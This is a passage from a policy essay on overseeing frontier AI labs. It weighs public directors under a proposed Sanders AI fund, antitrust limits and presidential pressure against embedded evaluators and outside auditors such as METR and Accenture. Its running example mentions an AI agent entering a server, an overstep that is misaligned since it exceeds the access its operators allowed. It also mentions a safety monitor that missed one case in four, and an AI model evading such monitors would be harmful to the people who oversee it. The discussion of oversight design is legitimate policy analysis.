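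Public directors at several labs could also make it easier for competitors to coordinate. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. American Action Forum argues that government directors across the industry would have the same effect as a shared director, even if they were different people, because they would have the same goals. It overstates the law in describing common ownership of competitors as generally illegal, since large index funds own shares in most big competing American companies.

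The commission could comply with the wording of section 8 by sending different people to each lab. Competition authorities have argued that a company can break the rule even if different people represent it on each board. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it is part of the government, and a commission inside the Treasury could make a similar argument.

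The bill's rule on voting at competing companies could cause more trouble for safety. The commission could not use its votes at those companies in any way that had the effect of coordinating how they compete. This is sensible for prices, but it might also forbid the fund from asking competing labs to delay a release. In the release example, the managers are hurrying mainly because a competitor is about to release a similar agent. A fund that owned half of both labs could remove that reason by asking both to wait. Congress could allow an exception for safety delays that the commission announced publicly.

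The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that Sanders wants political control of the companies. Sanders would probably not dispute this, since he wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions. Some critics, such as Schneier on Security in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), share his worry about the power of a few technology companies but prefer a different remedy.

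Public directors could also push for a release. A President who wanted the agent for the armed forces might press the commission to replace any director who opposed releasing it. Under the bill, the President could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection might not survive after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The President would still need the Senate's consent for any new commissioner, but this would be a weak check if the President's party controlled the Senate.

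Narrower powers would reduce the danger. A director who could only demand test records, delay a release for two weeks and report to a regulator would be much less useful to a President than one who could help choose the chief executive. But a two-week delay might be too short to protect the public.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

The labs prefer outside experts to public directors. In the White House accord, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The terms overlap, but an auditor typically checks whether a company followed its safety procedures, while an embedded evaluator works inside the lab and can examine models during training.

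In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

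An embedded evaluator might have seen the agent enter the server on the day it happened, and could have rerun all 200 tests with the monitor on. A part-time director could not have done as much. But the evaluator has no vote, so managers could read the results and release the agent anyway. The evaluator could then pressure them mainly by publishing the results.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose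 whether it made major cuts. A reader might therefore know that OpenAI had made major cuts to a report but not whether they concerned the server.

Embedded evaluators may also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. A lab can decline to renew the contract of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, but its managers cannot dismiss a director.

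In this example, an outside auditor would probably arrive too late to affect the release. Months afterward, it might find that managers had broken the lab's own rules by accepting a monitor that missed one case in four. That finding could make managers more careful next time if the auditor had clear rules to apply, but NPR reports that outside evaluators currently work without uniform rules.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings do not influence a lab's decisions. A public director could help give them that influence. The board could require the evaluator to send its full report to the public director and the chief executive at the same time, and could require board approval for any release the evaluator opposed. The director would then have the kind of expert help that Stone wanted, and managers could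 not remove unfavorable findings before the director saw the report. Managers would still choose the evaluator, so the public director would also need a veto over its hiring and dismissal.
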